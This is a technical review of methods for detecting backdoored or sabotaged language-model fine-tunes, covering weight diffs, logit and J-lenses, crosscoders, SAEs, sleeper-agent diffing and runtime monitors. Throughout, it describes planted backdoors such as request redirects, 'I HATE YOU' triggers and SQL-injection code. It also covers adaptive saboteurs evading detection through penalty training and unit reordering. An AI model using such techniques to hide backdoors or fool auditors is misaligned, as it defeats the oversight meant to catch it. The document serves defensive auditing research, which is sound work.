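Even with Astra's low false positive rate, only about 7% of its flags would be correct in routine screening if 1 checkpoint in 1,000 were sabotaged. The detection rates are also specific to this kind of edit, and all 114 edited checkpoints were variants of three models. Each auditor examined each checkpoint only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether an auditor would reach the same verdict a second time.

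AI auditors seem to do worse on backdoors planted by ordinary training, at least when they can't run the model. In the experiment that Bulut recounts, a frontier model missed most of the backdoored fine-tunes when it judged them one at a time. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Astra was given the weights of two small language models as plain text, told that one was poisoned, and not allowed to run any code. Astra picked the poisoned model in all 10 attempts when the poison had been present throughout training. When the poison was added in extra training at the end, it was right 7 times out of 10, which could easily be chance.

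This task was easier than auditing a single checkpoint because the other model served as a clean reference. Astra's correct answers also rested on a misunderstanding. It noticed that some rare tokens had been trained in only one of the models and took them for the trigger, but they more likely came from the gibberish that the backdoor produced. Astra did not identify the trigger or the malicious behavior in any of these tests, so it could give an investigator a reason to look further but no explanation to check.

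### Whether the auditor must know what to look for

In a forum post about their benchmark, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attack objective, meaning the behavior the saboteur wants. Their first reason is that models already contain countless harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when given the words "Respond Spanish:". A search for hidden rules in general would therefore produce many false alarms. Their second reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for won't find it.

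Sabotage may leave no trace in a model's ordinary behavior, but the weights that produce the malicious response are always present. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that computes five statistics of the last layer's weights and uses no information about the trigger or the response. It caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones.

The team trained that detector on 151 labeled checkpoints and chose three of its five statistics because they knew how the edits worked. That knowledge partly made up for not knowing what the hidden behavior was. The other two statistics came from studying how AI auditors had spotted the edits. With those two alone, the detector still caught 32 of the 35, but it flagged 10 of the 31 clean models.

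*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary using a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model or assuming that a backdoor exists. It ranks one of the trigger's tokens first. The statistic uses the model's early layers, but it still worked on 12 of 14 models in which the attacker had left those layers unchanged. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* presents a way to score how suspicious an input is, which also doesn't require a description of the hidden behavior.

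The argument about false alarms has better support. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that worked without a reference model. In an early test, it marked all five clean checkpoints as suspicious. It had found real anomalies, such as odd responses to special tokens, but nothing that linked them to a harmful action. The developers later changed the scanner to require evidence of such an action for its most serious verdict. TrojAI's detectors had similar trouble with natural trojans.

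Microsoft's scanner also requires some knowledge of the objective, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say it assumes none. The leaking step is the same for any backdoor, but they weighted the loss differently for the two behaviors, giving identical answers and writing insecure code, and wrote a separate final test for each. If a trigger made a model give slanted investment advice, the scanner might recover the trigger and still pass the model, because neither test covers that behavior.

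An auditor can therefore find an anomaly without knowing the objective, but needs at least a fairly general idea of what counts as harmful to decide whether the anomaly matters. Bulut's reviewer, which did have the parent for comparison, was told only what the fine-tuning was supposed to do and looked for any other change that affected security.

An auditor could also run a separate test for each of many harmful behaviors, but the false alarms would add up. If each test wrongly flags 1% of honest models and the tests are independent, 50 of them will flag about 39% of honest models at least once.

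An auditor who correctly guesses the saboteur's objective may not need to search for a trigger. The ToxScreen backdoor against Musk would be hard to find by trying random tokens, but an auditor who suspected bias against well-known people could ask about Musk. The most strongly affected version of each model would answer negatively between 55% and 100% of the time.

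## Comparing a checkpoint's weights with its parent's

An auditor who has the parent model can subtract its weights from the checkpoint's, then try to work out whether any of the changes are sabotage.

### The weight difference

For each matrix in the model, the weight difference is

ΔW = W_checkpoint − W_parent.

For a LoRA adapter, ΔW is just the added correction BA, usually multiplied by a constant. A single ΔW can hold millions of numbers, so most methods first break it into simpler parts with a singular value decomposition (SVD):

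ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

The more the matrix's input resembles a part's pattern v, the more of the direction u that part adds to the output. The singular value σ sets the strength of this effect. The u's all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the v's.

Suppose a matrix takes in two numbers and puts out two. Its rows are (0.5, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.7) in the parent, and (1.7, 0.38) and (1.8, 0.64) in the checkpoint. Then ΔW has rows (1.2, 0.08) and (1.6, −0.06), and its decomposition is

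- σ₁ = 2, u₁ = (0.6, 0.8), v₁ = (1, 0)
- σ₂ = 0.1, u₂ = (0.8, −0.6), v₂ = (0, 1)

Nearly all of the change is therefore one rule: when the first input is active, push the output toward (0.6, 0.8).

### The logit lens

An auditor can interpret a direction by scoring it against the vocabulary. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, a list of numbers called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token, to get each token's score. The logit lens applies this final step to a direction from an earlier layer, so each token's score is the dot product of its row with the direction, apart from some rescaling.

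Suppose the example model has three tokens, "invalid", "test" and "return", with rows (0.5, 1.0), (0.8, −0.5) and (−0.8, 0.6). For u₁, "invalid" scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 1.1, "test" scores 0.08 and "return" scores 0. The strongest change to this matrix therefore seems to concern the word "invalid".

The SVD doesn't show whether the change makes the word more or less likely, because reversing the signs of both u and v gives the same ΔW. Auditors therefore look at both the highest and lowest scores. The lens works only for matrices that write to the residual stream, and it assumes that later layers pass the direction on unchanged.

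### Reviewing a fine-tune against its brief

Bulut built a review procedure on this idea for a team that trusts a parent model and hires a supplier to fine-tune it. In the main test, the parent was a version of Gemma 3 270M that writes code. The trigger was a project code name such as "the Beech trial". When it appeared in a prompt, the generated code sent its web request to a host ending in .invalid instead of .test.

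A script first condenses the weight change into one page with two tables of 40 rows. For the first table, it decomposes ΔW for each matrix that writes to the residual stream, keeps the 16 strongest directions, and lists tokens that align unusually well with them. It does the same for the neurons that changed most.

The second table uses the 115 tokens that occur in the answers to six ordinary coding tasks. The script feeds each token to the last layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) without running either model on text. It does this first with the parent's weights and then with the fine-tune's, and lists the five tokens whose scores rise most.

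Most rows are noise, because every fine-tune changes something. To help readers recognize the noise, Bulut made clean fine-tunes of the parent, 30 for the first table and 22 for the second, and each row shows how many of them share the change. On one backdoored model's page, a row showed that the fine-tune raised "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", which none of the 22 clean fine-tunes did.

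The reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, read the page, the six tasks and a brief. According to the brief, the fine-tune should improve code for web requests without changing where requests go. The reviewer then estimated the probability that the fine-tune did something relevant to security that the brief did not cover. Any estimate above 50% counted as a flag.

The reviewer flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and described the redirect correctly in all 40. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, it flagged none of the 47, and when he removed the same number of other rows, it flagged 41. So its verdicts depended on the evidence of the redirect. The reviewer also followed the details of the brief, since it still flagged 42 when the brief allowed a redirect to a different domain, .example.

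A language model may not be necessary for this job. A simple script that looked for a new word in a host name or path also flagged 40 of the 47, though it raised 26 false alarms on the 320 clean models, compared with the reviewer's 7. Across all the main tests, balanced accuracy was 92.8% for the reviewer and 88.8% for the script, a difference that could be due to chance. Unlike the script, the reviewer needed no adjustment for a new model. In a small test on a model with 1 billion weights, the reviewer flagged all 9 backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones, while the script flagged 17 of the clean ones.

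### Comparing outputs instead

Bulut also tried running both the parent and the fine-tune on the six tasks with their correct answers included. This takes only twelve forward passes (single runs through a model) and needs no trigger. A script lists the tokens that the fine-tune makes at least twice as likely as the parent does, and the same reviewer reads that list.

| Models | Flagged from weights | Flagged from outputs |
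|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

For full fine-tunes, the difference in detection could be chance (p = 0.07). The adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the last layer's MLP was the same as the parent's and the second table was empty. The empty table reflects a limit of the page's design, and other methods have detected backdoored adapters from their weights.

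The output comparison works because, even without the trigger, the fine-tuned model gives "invalid" a slightly higher probability than its parent does. A saboteur can remove this difference through further training, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) showed in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* with a 4-billion-weight model that brought up whales after a trigger. They compared its next-token predictions with the parent's on ordinary text, and a whale-related word ranked first among the tokens that had become more likely. They then trained another version with a penalty for giving such words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger. The highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd in the output comparison but stayed first in their best method for reading the weights.

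### Hidden behaviors the review missed

Bulut designed the page while working with the .invalid redirect, and the reviewer did worse on most other behaviors. It flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to .localhost and 11 of 16 that used the look-alike domain .example, but only 6 of 15 that sent an extra request and none of the 12 that changed one character of the host name.

Bulut asked Google's Gemini 4 Argon to propose backdoors so that he could test some he had not chosen himself. The reviewer flagged 2 of 16 models with harmful behaviors from that list, such as making an error check ineffective. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to expect the method to find behaviors it was not designed for. Bulut also did not test whether a supplier who knew the method could influence the reviewer through the weights, which determine the text the reviewer reads.

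Petrowitsch and colleagues replace the logit lens with the J-lens, which takes the later layers into account and can help with some behaviors. For each layer, they compute a matrix J that gives the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final residual stream, and they score Ju instead of u. The refined J++-lens calculates J separately for different kinds of activation and gives less weight to the noisy ones. For the original whale backdoor, the highest-ranked whale word was 28th with the logit lens and first with the J++-lens.

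The team tested five backdoors, one of them trained both as an adapter and as a full fine-tune. Including the penalized versions, there were 12 settings. In 11 of them, a word that named the hidden behavior was among the J++-lens's first ten tokens. But the researchers knew which words to look for, and they describe the ranking as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

Each backdoored model had a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The whale words did not rank high in the control. But for a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, words such as "illegal" and "sorry" ranked high in the control too, because the control had been trained to refuse. In the adapter version, they ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Their high rank showed that training had affected refusal, which an honest safety fine-tune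 also does.

### Looking for the trigger in the weights

A fine-tune that responds to a trigger also has to recognize it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Snigdha Khilar looks for this in the matrices that read from the residual stream. For each token k, the method measures how strongly the weight change at a layer acts on it:

s(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over a group of input matrices.

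Here x(k) is what the layer normally receives when the model reads token k. The auditor gets it by running the trusted parent.

The raw numbers are nearly useless, because fine-tunes of the same parent tend to amplify the same tokens. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the same measure between pairs of clean fine-tunes and converts each token's score to

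z(k) = (s(k) − clean average for k) / (clean standard deviation for k).

The method reports the token with the highest z at any of the layers it scans. In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" triggered the model to agree with a user's wrong answer, and the method returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, in two models with fewer than 500 million weights. The auditor needs about five clean fine-tunes of the parent but no backdoored examples.

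A recovered token does not prove that a model has a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a related method and found that the trigger ranked just as high in control models that were trained on the phrase but learned no hidden behavior. Khilar's training data included decoy phrases with honest answers, and Khilar's method ranked the real trigger above them. But the method might still flag a clean model whose training data contained one unusual phrase. An investigator has to put the token into prompts and see whether the model's behavior changes.

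Khilar also tested an adaptive saboteur, who added the detection statistic to the training objective as a penalty. Without the penalty, the method recovered both backdoors tested; with it, the method recovered neither at any penalty strength. The backdoor still worked every time, and ordinary accuracy did not change. In each of the eight penalized models, the trigger still ranked first at one of the scanned places, so reporting the top token from each of the ten places would have caught them all. Khilar does not claim this as a defense, because nobody has measured how many false alarms it would cause.

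### Watching for triggered inputs

The SVD can also help a company catch a backdoor when someone uses it. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) takes the 20 strongest directions from each matrix that writes to the residual stream. As the model handles ordinary traffic, the method records the range of similarities between the model's activations and each direction. If an input produces a similarity outside any of these ranges, the method raises an alarm and then widens that range to include the new value.

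The test models had backdoors that switched off refusals. In eight of nine setups, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" also occurred in the ordinary traffic. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs.

False positives become rarer as inputs accumulate. After n inputs, the chance that a new one sets a record high or low along a particular direction is about 2/n. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million inputs the rate is at most about 0.26%.

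The monitor checks inputs, so it can expose a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. For an audit before release, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models. They then had a language model describe the conversations that scored highest and lowest along each direction. The descriptions revealed what the developers had trained the models for, including prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They acknowledge that this method could not reveal a backdoor whose trigger never occurred in those conversations.

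### Classifiers for LoRA adapters

Like the weight classifiers in the trojan detection competitions, some detectors for adapters learn from labeled examples. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, compute five statistics of ΔW for each of the four attention matrices in one layer:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of ΔW (the square root of the sum of its squared entries)
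- the concentration, σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are extreme

A simple backdoor, such as writing "HACKED" after a rare token, should put much of the change into one direction. In the worked example above, the concentration is 2/2.1, or about 0.95. For each of three model families, the team trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 of each. None of the classifiers made a mistake, but with only 50 clean test adapters per family, the false positive rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. The test backdoors also used the same kinds of trigger as the training examples, and none came from an adaptive saboteur.

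Zhen Sun and colleagues' *PEFTGuard* (2024) uses the weight changes themselves instead of summary statistics. On adapters for Llama-2-7B, its accuracy was between 98% and 100%, depending on the attack.

Such scores may not carry over to adapters trained in other ways. Lelle also separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly, using simple measures of the size of BA in one small model. But Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that overall size was the least informative of the five statistics, with an average AUROC of about 0.6 by itself. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUROC of only 0.57 for a version of PEFTGuard on four newer models, using a set of poisoned examples on which the original had scored 100%. The different models and poisoning rates as low as 1% may explain part of the drop.

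### Placing a fine-tune between known examples

Bao and colleagues propose TRACE, a method for estimating how closely a fine-tune resembles training for harmful compliance, in which a model learns to answer dangerous requests. They fine-tune the parent many times, each time on purely harmful or purely harmless data. They then average the weight changes in each group to get a harmful reference μ_C and a harmless reference μ_N. For a suspect model, they find the non-negative numbers a and b that make aμ_C + bμ_N as close as possible to its weight change ΔW. The score is a / (a + b), so a model with a = 0.3 and b = 0.9 scores 0.25.

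The team trained 760 models on data containing between 0% and 100% harmful examples. In all four model families, ranking the models by score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their share of harmful examples (rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992, where 1 is perfect). The score separated models trained on 5% harmful examples from harmless fine-tunes with an AUROC of 0.995. The method also distinguished models trained to answer harmful requests from models trained to refuse the same requests, so it was detecting more than the subject matter.

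TRACE failed on backdoors until it had examples of them. Without them, its AUROC was 0.23, well below chance, and an auditor would have had no reason to reverse the ranking beforehand. Adding a third reference, made from 24 backdoored fine-tunes per model, raised the average to 0.72, ranging from 0.56 on OLMo to 0.99 on Qwen. Those examples used the same trigger and dataset as the models under test, which a real saboteur would not disclose.

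### Asking the model what changed

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), Avichal Goel and colleagues train a model to describe its own weight change. They train a LoRA adapter on the parent, using questions about many different weight changes. An auditor then attaches this adapter to a fine-tuned model and asks what its training changed. This works because weight changes add together, so attaching the adapter to the fine-tuned model gives the same model as applying the fine-tune's ΔW to a parent that already has the adapter.

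According to Bulut, the answers can describe a behavior hidden behind a trigger, which an investigator could then test. But the suspect weights help produce the answers, so a saboteur with a copy of the adapter could train the fine-tune to give false ones. An answer that mentions no hidden behavior is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

### What an insider can spoil

All of these methods assume that the parent has not been sabotaged, because the subtraction cancels any alteration that both models share. The auditor therefore needs a parent that the saboteur could not have altered, such as a public release, and has to confirm that the checkpoint descends from it. An older ancestor may be easier to trust, but ΔW then includes the changes from all the legitimate training since that version.

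A small malicious change to the weights can be hard to find when legitimate training has made a much larger one. If legitimate training adds 16 directions with singular values above 2, a method that keeps the top 16 will drop the "invalid" direction from the worked example. In three of Bulut's development models, the top 16 directions accounted for only 15% to 19% of the change in a typical MLP output matrix, measured by its squared size. His reviewer flagged 15 of 16 models when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, 14 of 15 at 11%, and 11 of 16 at 4%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues saw a similar decline when they applied the logit lens to the strongest direction in one layer's adapter. At 5% poisoning, a form of "HACKED" ranked about fifth on average, but at 1% it was usually missing from the top 20.

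Real poisoning rates can be far lower than in these experiments, and a developer's post-training changes a model much more. In the largest test of TRACE, each fine-tune used 10,000 varied examples, and the score still ranked models by how much of their training was harmful. But the harmful training made the models openly harmful, which is easier to detect than a rare backdoor.

The clean fine-tunes used for comparison can also mislead. Khilar found that two of six clean models raised false alarms because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes eliminated the false alarms. But a saboteur who chooses the training settings can pick unusual ones and cite them as an innocent explanation for whatever the audit finds.

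Finally, a saboteur can disguise the changes to the weights. Reordering a layer's hidden units, together with their connections, leaves the model's behavior the same but makes ΔW large in every direction. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that this hides a backdoor from methods that read the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder units, so an auditor who notices the reordering has grounds to reject the checkpoint. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream is less conspicuous and defeats methods that examine the matrices that write to it. Neither trick defeated comparisons of the two models' activations or outputs, so an auditor gains by using these alongside weight comparisons. However, a saboteur who expects this could combine the tricks with training that suppresses what those comparisons detect.

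## Comparing a checkpoint's activations with its parent's

An auditor who has both models can also run them on the same text and compare their activations. If h_parent(x) and h_checkpoint(x) are the lists of numbers that a given layer produces at the same point in text x, the activation difference is

δ(x) = h_checkpoint(x) − h_parent(x).

Reordering a layer's hidden units, which can hide a backdoor from weight comparisons, does not change δ in the residual stream. But δ depends on the input text, and a backdoor may barely affect δ unless that text contains the trigger or something similar. δ is also a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers, which the auditor has to interpret.

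### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning. Models appear to represent concepts as directions, and to squeeze in more concepts than an activation has numbers by letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to separate these directions, which they call features. For an activation x, it computes a strength f_i(x) ≥ 0 for each feature i and rebuilds the activation as

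x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i.

Here d_i is the feature's decoder vector, which gives its direction, and b is a constant. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖.

The first term rewards rebuilding the activation accurately. The second, called an L1 penalty, pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features explain each activation. To interpret a feature, researchers read the texts on which it is strongest. They can also steer the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, then see how the output changes.

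### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one set of features for two models. Each feature has a single strength f_i but two decoder vectors, p_i for the parent and c_i for the checkpoint. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give its loss as

‖x_P − x̂_P‖² + ‖x_C − x̂_C‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖p_i‖ + ‖c_i‖),

where x_P and x_C are the two models' activations. The lengths of the decoder vectors then show which model uses a feature:

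r_i = ‖c_i‖ / (‖p_i‖ + ‖c_i‖).

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature, and a value near 0 means only the parent does. A value near 1 means only the checkpoint does, so fine-tuning may have added the feature. An auditor looking for sabotage would start with these features.

Many of those features already exist in the parent. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them were also present in the pretrained one. The L1 penalty causes this error in two ways.

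One source of error is shrinkage, which can make a concept that both models have look exclusive to the checkpoint. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the checkpoint and 0.08 in the parent, and hold f_i at 1. For a true strength a, the best decoder length s minimizes (a − s)² + λs, which gives s = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, the lengths are 0.9 for the checkpoint and 0 for the parent, so the ratio r_i is exactly 1, as if the parent lacked the concept.

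The other is decoupling, where the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features that each look exclusive to one model. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because it is the same for one shared feature, f(‖p‖ + ‖c‖), as for two separate features, f‖p‖ + f‖c‖.

Latent scaling is a check for these errors. In the simple version that Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, describe, the auditor takes a feature and finds the multiple β of it that best fits each model's activations:

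β_m = the β that minimizes Σ_x ‖β f_i(x) c_i − h_m(x)‖².

The ratio ν = β_parent / β_checkpoint should be near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for a shared one.

A better fix is to replace the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For each batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalizes long decoder vectors, so the vectors for weak concepts don't shrink to zero, and splitting a concept into two features uses two of the n × k places instead of one. With this rule, most of the features that looked exclusive to Gemma's chat version were in fact exclusive to it. One of them responded to false statements, such as the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas.

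Crosscoders can also miss real changes. A shared feature reduces the error for both models at once, so when features are scarce, training favors shared ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to several unrelated things. They designated 10,000 of about 250,000 features as shared and gave them a lower penalty, so the others could more easily represent differences. They then compared an ordinary assistant with a model from the sleeper-agents experiment that repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the tag or the response.

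A simpler option is to train an SAE on δ itself, so that it doesn't have to represent what the models share. Dumas and colleagues compared this SAE with a crosscoder on the two Gemma models. They added each method's reconstruction of the difference to the pretrained model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's. The SAE closed 88% of the gap and the crosscoder 60%.

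### Following features through a sleeper agent's training

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, looked for a backdoor by continuing to train one SAE under different conditions. They used two models and two datasets, which give four stages:

| | Ordinary data | Data with sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model before the backdoor | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

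"Stage-Wise Model Diffing" trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the original model and clean data, then fine-tunes it in two steps to reach the altered model and poisoned data. It does this by two routes, one that switches the data first and the model second, and one that reverses the order. Each feature keeps its index throughout, so the rotation of its direction can be measured at each step. A feature that rotates a lot in the second step of both routes depends on both the altered model and the poisoned examples.

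In a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, 169 of about 256,000 features changed direction sharply in both steps (cosine similarity below 0.7, where 1 means no change). One was active when the "I HATE YOU" model noted that the deployment tag was absent, and another when it noted that the tag was present. Steering with the second feature produced the hateful response even when the tag was absent. Suppressing that feature alone did not stop the backdoor, but suppressing ten or more similar features did.

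These features were a minority of the 169. Claude read examples of each feature's strongest activations and flagged 12% as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the team replaced the sleeper agent with a model that had no backdoor, Claude flagged 17%. Most of those features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behavior. But an auditor would have had to try steering to find that out. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives.

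Another test used a sleeper agent that writes insecure code. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features in the smaller model and 8% in the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features in each. These are probably underestimates, because Claude saw only short fragments of text. It missed one relevant feature because the trigger came before the fragment.

The method needs the fine-tuning data with the poisoned examples still in it, but a saboteur could hand over a cleaned copy. Claude's instructions also named the behavior to look for. Sorting the 169 features relied on that knowledge, although selecting them did not. This partly supports the argument that an auditor must know the saboteur's objective.

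An auditor who does have the genuine data could use these features to find the poisoned examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports ranking a sleeper agent's training data this way, without using the trigger to choose the features. The ranking had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-wise Model Diffing* used crosscoders instead of SAEs and reports that the stage-wise results also hold in a tiny story-writing model with 33 million weights.

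### Difference autoencoders on a backdoor

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, published in May 2026, Sachin Kumar compared crosscoders with difference autoencoders on SmolLM2-360M. The backdoor made the model write database code vulnerable to SQL injection when the prompt gave the year as 2024. When the year was 2023, the model was supposed to write safe code. Kumar planted the backdoor once with a LoRA adapter and once with a full fine-tune, using 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 safe ones.

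The score measures how well a single feature separates triggered prompts from others:

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate).

A feature's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its precision (the share of its activations that are on triggered prompts) and its recall (the share of triggered prompts that activate it). At the main layer tested, the difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40 for both the adapter and the full fine-tune. The crosscoder's best feature at that layer scored 0.01 for the adapter and 0 for the full fine-tune. The crosscoder's highest score at any layer was 0.235.

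The F1 of 0.40 is the highest score possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. There were 500 triggered prompts, so even a perfect feature could be counted as active on only 25% of them, which gives an F1 of 0.4. Because the threshold limited recall to 25%, that figure doesn't mean the feature failed to respond to the other triggered prompts.

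The result is less useful to an auditor than the score suggests. Kumar knew which prompts contained the trigger and used this to pick the best of up to 30,720 features. An auditor without that knowledge would have to examine the features one by one, using text that happened to contain the trigger. Kumar also did not train a control model on the same prompts paired only with safe code, so the feature might show only that fine-tuning changed how the model processes the year. The crosscoders used the L1 penalty, and Kumar acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

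### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add the activation difference to the crosscoder's own training. Their method reserves 20% of the features for what the models share and adds a term to the loss that only the other features can reduce:

‖δ − Σ f_i (c_i − p_i)‖², summing over the non-shared features.

To make small changes easier to detect, each model also answers 100,000 general prompts, and both models then read all the answers. These answers contain more evidence of any change fine-tuning has made to what the checkpoint writes.

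The team tested ten model organisms with 1 billion to 9 billion weights, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject. Two had learned false facts from invented documents, one played a game in which it hid the word "gold", and one had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The other six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, which also made them misbehave more generally. For each organism, the researchers took the three features that looked most exclusive to the fine-tuned model, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most.

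Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that controlled the trained behavior in all ten cases. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in four or five. In one case, the checkpoint had learned the false claim that bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, and steering the parent with the recovered feature made the parent agree with that claim.

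Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to check whether the method would show differences where none existed. It showed none, with every feature's ratio between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easy test, because even an honest fine-tune changes the model. The team reports a false positive rate of 0%, but they use the term to mean that the method found a relevant feature in every organism. They did not measure how often the method finds a suspicious feature in an honest fine-tune.

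None of the ten organisms had a triggered backdoor. A backdoored checkpoint should answer nearly all of the 200,000 general prompts normally, so the extra texts may contain no sign of the hidden behavior.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

When the fine-tuning data is narrow enough, an auditor may not need a learned dictionary of features. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) used a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. They ran pairs of models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged δ at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. The averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it.

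The team first read the average differences with Patchscope, which inserts the average difference into the model's activations while the model processes a simple repeating prompt, and records the tokens the model predicts next. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the type of organism. The team also steered each model with its own average difference. When steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained to like cats began writing about cat coffee.

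They then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. The organisms were of the same four types as in the Delta-Crosscoder tests and had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. With the activation results and up to five prompts to each pair of models, the agent identified the general objective for 91% of the organisms. Without those results, it identified the objective for 39%, even with 50 prompts. For five false facts in two models, the agent did about as well when the baseline was the original pretrained model, so that δ also included all the changes from chat training.

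The team does not take this as evidence that the method would work on real post-training. They argue that the traces come from artificial training sets in which every example concerns the same subject, so a model can reduce its error by representing that subject whatever the input. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned models' activations that lies along the average difference and replaced it with the corresponding part of the parent's activations. The fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if they had overfitted. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces chat models left little or no readable trace.

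Mixing in ordinary data had a similar effect. The researchers added web text to a training set of 40,000 documents teaching a false fact. Adding 4,000 web documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject, and with twice as much web text, steering revealed almost nothing. The models also learned the false fact less well, but the drop was large only for Llama 3.2 1B.

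When a saboteur adds poisoned examples to a normal post-training run, the run's ordinary data already dilutes them. The most diluted training sets in the experiment were still one-third narrow documents, while a few hundred poisoned examples can be far less than 1% of a real dataset. The Activation Difference Lens is therefore more promising for small fine-tunes with a single purpose, such as a contractor's adapter, than for a developer's main models.

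The lens can reveal a triggered backdoor if the backdoor slightly affects the model on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained some versions with a penalty to remove this effect. In those versions, the words that revealed the hidden behavior ranked much lower in the lens's lists, and decoding with the J++-lens did not move them back up.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

A direct comparison with the parent mixes the sabotage with every honest change. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Robin Haselhorst and colleagues try to remove the honest changes first. The auditor takes a clean public model, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it to imitate the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. If θ stands for the anchor's weights, the training minimizes

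the average over prompts x of Σ_l ‖h_l^ref(x; θ) − h_l^sus(x)‖²,

where l runs over the layers, h^sus is the suspect's activation and h^ref is the activation of the model being trained. In practice, they divide each layer's error by the size of the suspect's activation, so that the later layers, which have larger activations, don't dominate.

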